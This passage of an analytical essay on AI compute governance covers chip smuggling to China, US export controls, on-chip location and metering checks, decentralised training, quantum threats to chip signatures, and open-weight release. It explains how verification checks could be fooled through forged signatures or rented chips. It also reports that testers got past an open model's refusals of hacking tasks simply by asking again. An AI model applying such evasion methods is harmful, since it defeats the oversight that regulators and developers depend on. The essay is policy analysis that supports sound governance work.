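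The United States has about 75% of the total. Estimates for China vary. MUFG gives 15%, while The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*, citing an earlier Epoch AI estimate, gives about 10%. The lower number fits better with Epoch AI's work on smuggling, in which Isabel Juniewicz estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Her median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, a tenth of world sales.

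National shares also leave out rented compute, such as chips in Singapore or Malaysia that Chinese companies can use without importing them. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Large legal exports are spreading the chips further. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes a deal that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, the country would receive about as many chips in a little over a year as Juniewicz's median estimate for all those smuggled into China, and newer chips count for more than one H100 each.

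In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, and they had indicted three Chinese nationals in a similar case the previous November. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a news report, mentions at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. The bill would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to. The cases don't show what fraction of the smuggling investigators find, and Juniewicz's fivefold range gives a fair idea of how little anyone outside the trade knows.

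### Why a small share can be a large number

Juniewicz's median is only about 3% of the chips sold worldwide, but a training run takes a certain number of operations, regardless of the share of world supply used.

At 40% of its rated speed, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The run of 10^27 FLOP from the earlier example would take about 80,000 H100s a year, or 0.4% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. A registry that accounted for 99% of those chips would still miss 200,000, enough for two such runs at once. If the number of chips doubled and the registry still accounted for 99% of them, it would miss 400,000.

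A group that held 1% of Juniewicz's median in one place would have 6,600 H100-equivalents. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is Ho's central estimate, the group would reach the 10^27 capability after 1.1 years, compared with 3.7 years for the 16-chip cluster. If it falls threefold a year, the group would take 2.3 years and the cluster 7.8.

The smuggling figures are still a poor estimate of U, and probably too high. The chips are spread among many buyers, most of whom presumably use them for ordinary commercial work. More importantly, "untracked" here means only that the US government doesn't know where the chips are. The Chinese government may know where many of them are, and could declare them under an agreement that included China. All 660,000 count as a failure of US export controls, but only chips hidden from both governments would count as a failure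 of a joint US–Chinese limit on training, and Epoch AI's estimate doesn't measure how many of those there are.

### What US export rules require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American export controls on chips. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced that default with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. To qualify, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on, and an H100 scores about 16,000.

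The exporter must also certify several things about the sale:

- US customers will not wait longer for their own chips because of it.
- Exports of that product to China and Macau, measured by TPP, will not exceed half of what US customers have received.
- No military, intelligence or weapons-related user will get the chips or remote access to them.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the application lists any planned remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
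- An independent US laboratory will test chips from every shipment before it leaves.

A buyer that rents out computing also needs BIS's agreement before passing on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. This is an unusual attempt to control what the chips are used to produce as well as the chips. BIS learns from these checks who the first buyer is and who that buyer's customers are meant to be, but the checks don't require anyone to confirm afterwards where the chips are. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences.

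BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, covers a licence requirement that dates from 2023. Exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, even if the company operates elsewhere. Hogan Lovells (2026), a law firm, notes that the guidance did not oblige data centres that had received such chips without a licence to stop using them. A government may therefore find an untracked chip without regaining control of it.

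Neither document dealt fully with renting chips. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced an interim rule to stop companies from getting around the controls by using data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company based in a restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together towards the limit, and that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes.

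The limit of twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Running for a year at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform roughly 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, so the limit is low enough to cover serious training runs today.

The rule relies heavily on customer checks. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Exporters also need licences to ship to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for approved companies there. The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide and controlled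 the export of some model weights.

A court may narrow the new rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that export law did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that it had supported a bill to give it authority over such services. If the courts decide that BIS needed the bill, rented compute will fall outside the controls again until Congress acts.

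### Checking a chip after its sale

Export rules mostly govern transactions. To know what happens to a chip afterward, a regulator needs inspections or some function built into the chip. Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms for this and grades each as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no new science), requiring research and development, or speculative. The table lists seven of them, with their grades and what each could establish.

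| Mechanism | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Which chips a customer rented, and for how long | Chips outside the cloud | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | That a site uses as much power as a large cluster | Whether it trains AI or, say, simulates the climate | Deployable now, for rough detection |
| Inspection | What equipment is in a building | What happens between visits | Deployable now |
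| Chip registry | Who is supposed to hold each chip | Whether they still do | Near-term |
| Location check | That a chip is within some distance of a known server | What the chip computes, and for whom | Near-term in software; stronger hardware versions need research |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | What the operations were for | Needs research |
| Proof of training | That a model came from the training run its developer declared | Runs that nobody declared | Needs research |

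To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times how long it takes to return a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 1,500 kilometres in 5 milliseconds, so a chip whose reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the challenge is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing. Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari relies on here, think several dozen servers would be enough, and that setting up and maintaining the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The signatures would have to be secure, and a large quantum computer might one day forge some of those in use now.

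A correct reply proves where the chip is, within a margin, but not how it is being used. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Singapore and use it without moving it, which is why the November rule had to address renting separately. If a chip doesn't reply, it may have been moved, but it may also have broken down or lost its connection, and an inspector would have to find out which.

Location checks are close to becoming a legal requirement. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days of the law's passage, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Eastland reports that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it. Nvidia has also said it will require some cloud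 companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

Such a law would apply mainly to future sales. H100s already contain a secure component that could support location checks, so software could add them to some older chips, but people with smuggled chips have no reason to install it. Tracking would therefore slow the growth of the untracked stock, which would shrink only as chips wore out.

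On-chip metering is more ambitious. If every chip in a training run kept a trustworthy count of its operations, a regulator could add up the counts and see whether the run had crossed a threshold, whatever the developer had reported. Ansari describes three designs. The cheapest would adapt performance counters that H100s already have, but engineers built those for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an uncooperative owner. Another would spread thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, and ten thousand would add less than 1% to the area of an H100. The third would put a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world, and nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip down. The two more secure designs exist only on paper.

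Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty are the least mature. Domestic regulators can already do much of their work with cloud records, customer checks and inspections, because they have legal power over the companies. Rival states do not trust each other's records, so they would want metering and proofs of training, which still need research. Ansari thinks these mechanisms should reveal tampering but do not have to be impossible to defeat, like the seals the International Atomic Energy Agency uses at the nuclear sites it inspects.

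Governments can require new functions in every advanced chip only while a few companies in allied countries make all of those chips. Ansari expects that to last until about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. Development and deployment would take 5.5 to 8 years, according to the estimate cited earlier, so work that began when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. The faster programme would just meet the pessimistic date, and the slower one would miss it by about two years.

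Those closing dates are one author's scenarios, and the evidence on Chinese chipmaking behind them is mixed. One of Ansari's sources places China generations behind in lithography, while another reports that its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Egan reports that China's state chip fund has close to $100 billion to invest. Ansari also cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls lead the rival country to develop its own chips faster, which could bring the deadline forward.

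A Chinese chip supply chain would prevent the United States and its allies from imposing tracking without China's consent, although the Chinese government could still count chips at its own plants. Hardware controls would then depend on an agreement, and Ansari's grades suggest that the tools for verifying one may not be ready.

### Training spread over many sites

Everything so far assumes that a large training run needs a large cluster. Training has traditionally required very fast connections between chips, which meant putting them in one building. Kryś and colleagues describe newer methods that relax this requirement. Several groups of chips each train a copy of the model on different data and then combine what the copies have learned. Combining less often can reduce the communication between sites by up to a factor of 500, which may make ordinary internet connections fast enough.

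Their paper separates two practices that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the chips and no central organisation is in charge.

Distributed training is already normal for frontier models. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. They probably did this because few places can supply enough power for the largest runs at one site. Those runs drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and the paper cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Splitting a run makes its size somewhat harder to judge from one building, but each site is still a large data centre with a known owner. Legal thresholds count the total compute used to train a model, wherever the training takes place, so distributed training by a large company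 does little to weaken them.

Decentralised training could weaken them much more, but the runs have been far smaller. By mid-2025 startups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. GPT-4, released the year before INTELLECT-1, took well over a hundred times as much, and California's threshold is about 1,600 times as high. The decentralised models also scored worse on benchmarks than conventional models of the same size. Kryś and colleagues caution, however, that the developers mainly wanted to show that the method worked. Those startups had raised about $145 million between them by then, and runs have probably grown since.

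Even if the runs did not grow, the gap would eventually close because the compute needed for a given capability is falling. If it falls tenfold each year, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would be within reach of a run the size of INTELLECT-1 in 4.2 years. If it falls threefold each year, that would take 8.8 years. These estimates assume that scattered training is as efficient as training in one place, but the benchmark scores give some reason to doubt that.

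Decentralised training matters for the crossing point because it changes the meaning of U. When a training run needs fast connections between chips, U is the largest single pool of untracked chips. If scattered chips can work together efficiently, U approaches the total of all the untracked pools whose owners are willing to cooperate. A regulator could then no longer ignore small holdings, and the 1% of chips missing from a good registry would be a problem even if no two of them were in the same city.

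A training run in progress would also be harder to stop. Developers are working towards networks in which machines coordinate directly with one another, so that training continues when some of them drop out. None had fully achieved this by mid-2025. If they succeed, a government could not halt a run by ordering a company to stop it or by disconnecting a building.

Researchers disagree about how far this undermines control. Mueller, whom Ansari cites as the strongest sceptic, argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic. Ansari accepts that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if these methods keep scaling. Kryś and colleagues expect compute, and export controls on it, to stay important for the foreseeable future. They point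 out that scattering a training run changes where the chips can be but not how many it needs, and that large companies can adopt any improvement in the methods too.

That reply is convincing about who will lead, but it doesn't settle whether someone behind the leaders could develop dangerous capabilities. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 paper from MIRI, examines whether distributed training could weaken compute rules and recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblowing.

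The severity of the problem depends on how much compute people could pool from small and medium-sized clusters and home computers. Kryś and colleagues did not estimate this and listed it as future work. Until someone does, we don't know the largest plausible value of U for a decentralised run or the earliest date such a run could reach the crossing point.

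## What quantum computers could change

A training run spread across thousands of sites would still use ordinary chips. For some problems, quantum computers need far fewer operations than any known method on ordinary hardware. If training a neural network were one of those problems, the compute needed for a dangerous capability could fall suddenly and sharply, and a register of AI chips would no longer show who could train a model with that capability. Quantum computers could also weaken regulation by breaking the cryptography that chip checks depend on. The evidence that they could break this cryptography is much stronger than the evidence that they could make training easier.

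### Qubits, errors and logical qubits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition of both. Two numbers called amplitudes determine how likely a measurement is to give each result. Describing n qubits takes 2^n amplitudes, or about 10^18 for 60 qubits, and a single operation can change all of them. But nobody can read the amplitudes directly, because measuring the qubits gives only n ordinary bits and destroys the superposition. A quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, and researchers know how to do this only for problems with particular kinds of mathematical structure.

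Qubits are also unreliable. Designers of large machines often assume that about one operation in 1,000 fails, while breaking a common type of encryption key takes tens of millions of operations. Engineers therefore spread each protected unit of information, called a logical qubit, over many physical qubits and check them repeatedly for errors. The surface code, the most widely used scheme, takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits per logical qubit, according to *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026). A larger d gives stronger protection, and d = 31 takes about 1,900 physical qubits. The scheme works only if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, because above it the additional qubits introduce more errors than they remove.

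Newer codes need fewer physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a code that stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones. The code requires connections between distant qubits. In the paper's design, each qubit is a single atom held by lasers, which can move distant atoms next to each other during the computation.

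### Which problems get faster

The largest known quantum speedups are exponential or close to it. Shor's algorithm, from 1994, finds the prime factors of large numbers. As the numbers get larger, the steps it needs increase far more slowly than those of any known method for ordinary (classical) computers. Quantum computers have a similar advantage in simulating molecules and materials, which obey quantum physics.

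Grover's algorithm offers a smaller, quadratic speedup on a much wider class of problems. It finds one item among N candidates with about √N checks, so searching a trillion candidates takes about a million checks.

Training a neural network is unlike factoring a number or simulating a molecule. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists problems for which there is good evidence of a more than quadratic quantum speedup. The list includes factoring, simulation, some kinds of optimisation and some highly structured linear algebra, but not neural-network training. The compendium is selective and doesn't cover savings in memory, so the omission alone is weak evidence that training has no such speedup. But the contributors include researchers from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which would have a strong commercial interest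 in one.

### When a quadratic speedup pays

Machine learning could use a quadratic speedup, for example to search for good settings of a model. The saving has to make up for the slowness of error-corrected operations. Suppose a classical computer checks Rc candidates a second and a quantum computer checks Rq. Searching N candidates takes the first N/Rc seconds and the second √N/Rq seconds. The two times are equal when √N = Rc/Rq, and at that point each machine has been running for

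T = Rc / Rq² seconds.

If the classical computer checks 10^9 candidates a second and the quantum computer checks 10, they break even on a search of 10^16 candidates, which takes each of them 10^7 seconds, or about four months. The classical computer finishes any smaller search first. If 1,000 classical machines share the work, the break-even time rises to more than 300 years. Adding quantum computers helps less because Grover's algorithm is hard to divide among machines. A hundred quantum computers finish a search only ten times faster than one.

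Because Rq is squared, faster quantum hardware would greatly shorten the break-even time. At 10,000 checks a second instead of 10, the break-even time in the example would fall to ten seconds. The answer therefore depends on which rates are realistic.

In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) compared a single classical chip, about the size of an Nvidia A100, with a hypothetical quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits and takes 10 microseconds per logical operation. They deliberately favoured the quantum computer, for instance by ignoring most of its overheads, but found that it would still perform only about 10,500 low-precision multiplications a second, compared with 550 trillion for a classical chip designed for the task.

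At those rates, the break-even time would be about two months if checking a candidate took one multiplication, and it rises in proportion to the work in each check. Running a network with a million parameters on a single input takes about a million multiplications, which puts the break-even time at roughly 160,000 years, and today's language models are many thousands of times larger. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quadratic speedups are not enough and that many current proposals for training machine-learning models are likely dead ends. Larger speedups look much better. A cubic speedup could break even within about two weeks with up to about 45,800 multiplications per check, and a quartic one with up to 2.8 million.

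Newer work has not overturned this. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) made the same case, and *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites two later analyses that reach the same conclusion, one of which tracks the exact constant factors in Grover's algorithm. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) considered Bitcoin mining, which is almost pure search. They found that even a hypothetical quantum computer that completed each check in one microsecond, which they call fantastical, would be more than a hundred times slower than one popular mining machine. They say that unforeseen hardware with much faster error correction could make such searches worthwhile in the long term.

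Quantum computers also seem unlikely to take over AI training soon, because training runs are so large. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broad practical uses, including cryptography and chemistry, will take between 10^9 and 10^12 quantum operations. California's threshold for AI models is 10^26 ordinary operations. For a quantum computer limited to 10^12 operations to replace a training run of that size, each of its operations would have to replace an average of 10^14 ordinary ones.

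### Getting data in and results out

Some proposed algorithms are claimed to save that much by applying exponential speedups to the linear algebra in machine learning. Their stated running times usually leave out the time needed to load the data. The machine that Hoefler and colleagues imagine reads about one gigabit a second, one ten-thousandth the rate of the classical chip. It could read a trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, in about four and a half hours, which would be tolerable if it happened only once. But these algorithms read the data in superposition many times, and without a special memory the machine has to go through all of it again each time. Kammerlander and colleagues warn that for arbitrary data, loading alone may cancel an exponential advantage.

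The special memory would be quantum random access memory (QRAM), which lets an algorithm read many stored entries in superposition. Keeping it free of errors takes a great deal of classical processing. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) write that the processors needed for this could often solve the original problem.

Reading out the result is also difficult. Training produces a long list of weights, about a terabyte for the largest open models, but measuring n qubits yields at most n bits. Even if the final state of 10,000 logical qubits encoded those weights, the operators would need at least 800 million runs to read them all. Quantum computers are much better suited to questions with short answers, such as the factors of a number or the energy of a molecule.

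Classical algorithms have also caught up with several claimed quantum gains. In 2016, Kerenidis and Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers. Its running time grew only with the logarithm of the number of customers and products, exponentially better than any classical method then known. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) explains that this advantage came from assuming the input was stored in a structure that allowed quick sampling. Ewin Tang's *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018) removed the exponential gap by giving a classical computer the same structure.

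*Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (2019) extended the method to clustering, support vector machines (a way of sorting data into classes) and several other tasks. These results apply to data that a few underlying patterns can summarise, and a smaller, polynomial quantum speedup may remain. But they show that a claimed speedup over the best known classical algorithm can shrink when someone finds a better one.

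### The optimists' case

Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, argue that quantum computing and AI will merge. Maria Spiropulu is a physicist at Caltech who co-founded a quantum networking company, and Hartmut Neven runs Google's quantum AI laboratory, so both have a stake in the outcome. (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer did their sceptical analysis at Microsoft, which is also building quantum hardware.)

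Their boldest example is an algorithm for training certain wide and deep neural networks. Classical training on n examples, with about as many weights as examples, takes effort proportional to t × n² over t passes through the data. The quantum version would take about n steps to load the data into QRAM and log(n) steps per pass, or n + t × log(n) in total. For one pass through a trillion examples, that is about 10^12 steps instead of 10^24. A saving anywhere near a trillionfold would far exceed the 5,000-fold reduction needed to bring a 10^27 FLOP capability within reach of a hidden cluster of 16 chips, and it would make compute thresholds useless against anyone who had the machine.

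These expressions leave out constant factors and the slower speed of quantum operations. They also depend entirely on fast, error-corrected QRAM. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at a reasonable cost, and that greater than quadratic speedups for model training are established only for very specific optimisation problems.

Spiropulu and Neven have a better argument about the limits of theory. Researchers found by trial and error that classical neural networks work, and still can't fully explain why. Quantum versions might also work better than anyone can prove, but nobody can test them properly until quantum computers can handle datasets of useful size. This is a good reason not to treat the list of proven speedups as complete, but it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough by any particular date. Spiropulu and Neven themselves predict that AI will have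 become quantum by its hundredth birthday, in the 2050s.

Zhao and colleagues have the strongest recent result. Their method avoids QRAM by using each piece of data once, to rotate the quantum state slightly, and then discarding that data. They prove that for some tasks, including sorting data into two classes, any classical machine would need exponentially more memory than a small quantum computer. In simulations using film reviews and gene activity in single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits replaced 10,000 to a million times as many units of classical memory.

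However, the saving is in memory. Zhao and colleagues accept that a classical computer with enough memory would take a comparable time and may be faster in practice. Memory for the data does not keep people from training frontier models, since a trillion tokens fit on a few ordinary disks. The tasks are also far simpler than training a language model.

Spiropulu and Neven suggest two other uses that bear on regulation. Sending quantum states between data centres might reduce the communication needed to train one model at several sites, but every site would need quantum equipment, which would make hidden sites easier to notice. Quantum simulations could also supply accurate training data for chemistry models. A model trained on such data might become better at designing molecules, including harmful ones, with no increase in the FLOP that a threshold counts. This use relies on a well-established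 speedup, so it seems the more likely way for quantum computers to make a compute threshold less accurate.

### Forged signatures and stolen weights

Shor's algorithm breaks RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main kinds of public-key cryptography in use. In a public-key signature scheme, the owner signs messages with a private key and anyone can check them with the matching public key. A large enough quantum computer could derive the private key from the public one, which is impractical for a classical computer. Babbush and colleagues focus mainly on cryptocurrencies, but they note that elliptic-curve signatures also protect updates to firmware (the software built into a device), the start-up process of computers, web traffic and administrators' access to cloud systems.

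Checks on AI chips would depend on signatures too. In a location check, a quick, signed reply counts as proof that a chip is nearby, because only that chip should have its private key. Someone who derived the key could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Beijing. They could also sign a false count of the operations the chip had performed.

If every chip has its own key, forging replies for a whole cluster takes time. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a fast quantum computer could break the keys of the 1,000 richest accounts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, in under nine days. At that rate, breaking the keys of 10,000 chips would take about three months. The key with which a manufacturer signs its firmware would be a much better target, because anyone who had it could install software that disabled the checks on every chip that accepted the signature. Breaking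 that key would take only one computation, so even a slow quantum computer would be enough. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) describes one that would use 20,000 trapped-ion qubits.

Model weights face a related risk when developers send them between sites. A spy can record the encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later if the developers used a vulnerable key-exchange method. By then the model would be far behind the frontier, but it might still help design a pathogen. Weights in storage are safer because disk encryption normally uses a single secret key with no public counterpart. The best general quantum attack on this kind of encryption is a Grover search, which has the poor break-even times worked out above.

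The defence is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved standards for it, and Babbush and colleagues report that such methods already protect some internet traffic. Replacing the older methods everywhere will take much longer. NIST recommended phasing out vulnerable systems after 2030, according to Jacobs in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*. Computer Weekly's *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days* reports that regulators are pressing financial institutions to replace RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, by 2035. Chips can be especially hard to convert because no software update can replace a signature-checking key that the manufacturer has fixed permanently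 in the hardware.

The timing is better for AI regulation than these dates suggest. The more secure chip checks do not exist yet, and on Ansari's estimates they would take until the early 2030s to develop and deploy, so their designers can use post-quantum signatures from the start. The main risk is to software checks added to chips already sold, but many of those chips will be obsolete before a large quantum computer exists. If the designers of the more secure checks used older signatures anyway, a state with a secret quantum computer could send its treaty partners false reports that passed every test.

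### How close the machines are

Estimates of the hardware needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen quickly. In 2019 the leading estimate was 20 million physical qubits. Craig Gidney of Google reduced it to under one million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), using the same assumptions about hardware. Better methods alone therefore cut the estimate by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which is slower than the usual estimates for AI training. Later estimates are lower but assume hardware that is harder to build. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* summarises one of them, from an October 2026 preprint by the French company Alice & Bob.

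| Estimate | Type of qubit | RSA-2048 | 256-bit elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney, 2025 | Superconducting | Under 1 million qubits, under a week | Not estimated |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Superconducting, with long-range connections | About 100,000 qubits, nearly a month | Not estimated |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | Neutral atoms | About 102,000 qubits, 97 days | About 26,000 qubits, 10 days |
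| Babbush and colleagues, April 2026 | Superconducting | Not estimated | Under 500,000 qubits, about 20 minutes |
| Häner and colleagues, 2026 | Trapped ions | Not estimated | 20,000 qubits, 26 days |
| Alice & Bob, October 2026 | "Cat" qubits, which suppress one type of error | 22,593 qubits, 3.14 days | 29,588 qubits, 62 minutes |

Designers can use fewer qubits if they accept a longer computation. Clubic's *Le chiffrement qui protège les banques en ligne pourrait céder* reports that in the Alice & Bob design, about 610,000 qubits would break RSA-2048 in an hour and a quarter, while 21,188 would take just over eight days. Cain and colleagues' design could use only 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, but the computation would take years.

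Nobody has built any of these machines. Cain and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the most advanced processors had at most a few hundred physical qubits. Experimenters had run error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms, with errors at about half the threshold rate for error correction, and had separately trapped 6,100 atoms without computing with them. The Alice & Bob estimate assumes that a qubit can go 100 years without one kind of error, but the company has achieved 44 minutes. With a more realistic hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits instead of 22,593. Spiropulu and Neven report that Google's Willow processor was faster than classical supercomputers at calculating how information spreads through a quantum system. They expect this to help determine the structure of molecules.

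Costello (2026) reports in *Quantum computers to break our codes faster than expected* that IBM hopes to have an error-corrected system by 2029, and Jacobs reports that it aims for 100,000 physical qubits by 2033. Quantinuum is also aiming for a fully error-corrected machine in 2029. If IBM reaches 100,000 qubits on schedule, with the low error rates and long-range connections that the Pinnacle design requires, it could have a machine large enough to break RSA-2048 in 2033. These are company goals, and to meet them engineers would have to combine at scale many components that have so far worked only separately.

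Outsiders may also find it harder to judge how close the danger is. Babbush and colleagues withheld the details of their method to avoid helping attackers, and published a cryptographic proof that its central part works. They think others should stop publishing such details too, and governments presumably publish even less.

### Are quantum computers easier to control than AI chips?

Far fewer quantum computers exist than AI chips, and they need specialised equipment such as extreme cooling or precise lasers. In September 2024, BIS added quantum computers to the list of goods that need an American export licence, along with related components, software and some cooling systems. Whether the rule covers a machine depends on its number of physical qubits and their error rate. It starts at 34 qubits if errors are very rare and covers any machine with 2,000 or more. Britain, France, Canada and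 other allies introduced similar controls.

These controls cover machines much smaller than any estimate in the table requires, so they could apply before a dangerous machine exists. AI chip controls came only after companies had sold the relevant chips in large numbers. But the supply chain for quantum computers is harder to control. One company makes the lithography machines for all the most advanced AI chips, whereas Babbush and colleagues name more than fifteen developers working on five kinds of quantum hardware. A state that can't buy the parts for one kind may be able to build another.

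Quantum computers may also become less bulky. A university, Caltech, built the 6,100-atom array, and the smallest design that Cain and colleagues describe for breaking elliptic-curve keys needs only about twice as many atoms. Such a machine might fit in a laboratory that looks ordinary from outside. As with AI training, better methods keep reducing the amount of hardware needed, which leaves regulators less to look for.

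Renting would be another way around export controls, because customers can use a quantum computer over the internet. Breaking a key would occupy a large machine for hours or days, so a supplier could probably notice an attempt, but only if it examined what its customers ran.

Missing even one machine also matters more with quantum computers than with AI chips. A group with a few untracked AI chips can do little with them today, and a registry that misses 1% of all chips still limits how many people can train a large model. But one hidden quantum computer could be enough to forge a manufacturer's signature, and the states most able to build one are the ones whose compliance a treaty would need to check. Replacing the vulnerable signatures is a more dependable safeguard than trying to find every quantum computer, because it protects the checks however many exist.

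## Models that are copied or improved after training

Every way around a compute limit described so far requires someone to train a dangerous model without the regulator noticing. People who can copy a finished model need only its weights and enough chips to run it, which is far less than a hidden training run takes. Compute thresholds also rest on the assumption that training largely determines a model's capabilities, but since late 2024 developers have found effective ways to add capabilities afterwards.

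### Why nobody can take a released model back

Barnett's figures imply that a government trying to control the use of a frontier model would have to watch clusters thousands of times smaller than the one that trained it. Running a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which compiles past and present prices of running benchmarks, finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about five- to tenfold a year. Some of that drop comes from economic forces rather than better chips or methods, so people who run their own copies may not benefit from the full drop.

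Copying the weights of even the largest open models over a gigabit connection takes a little over two hours. A developer who deletes the weights can't prove that no copy survives, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would not prove it, because an attacker might recover the weights through a side channel, meaning the physical signals a chip gives off as it runs. Monitoring the developer after training may not be enough, because someone may already have taken a copy.

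Inspectors monitoring inference could look for forbidden work, such as weapons design, or confirm that chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to cover every cluster large enough to run the dangerous model. If a developer shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might still prevent further copying, though they would struggle to confirm that they had. If the weights were released publicly, the authorities would have no realistic chance of stopping their spread.

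A company that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses all of these options when it releases the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Copies of the model keep its training to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

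A released model can't be recalled, but how much someone can use it still depends on how many chips they have. A handful of chips can run a few copies, while running 10,000 takes a large cluster that a government has some chance of finding. Release therefore does the most damage when a harmful task needs only one copy.

### Capability that a training threshold doesn't count

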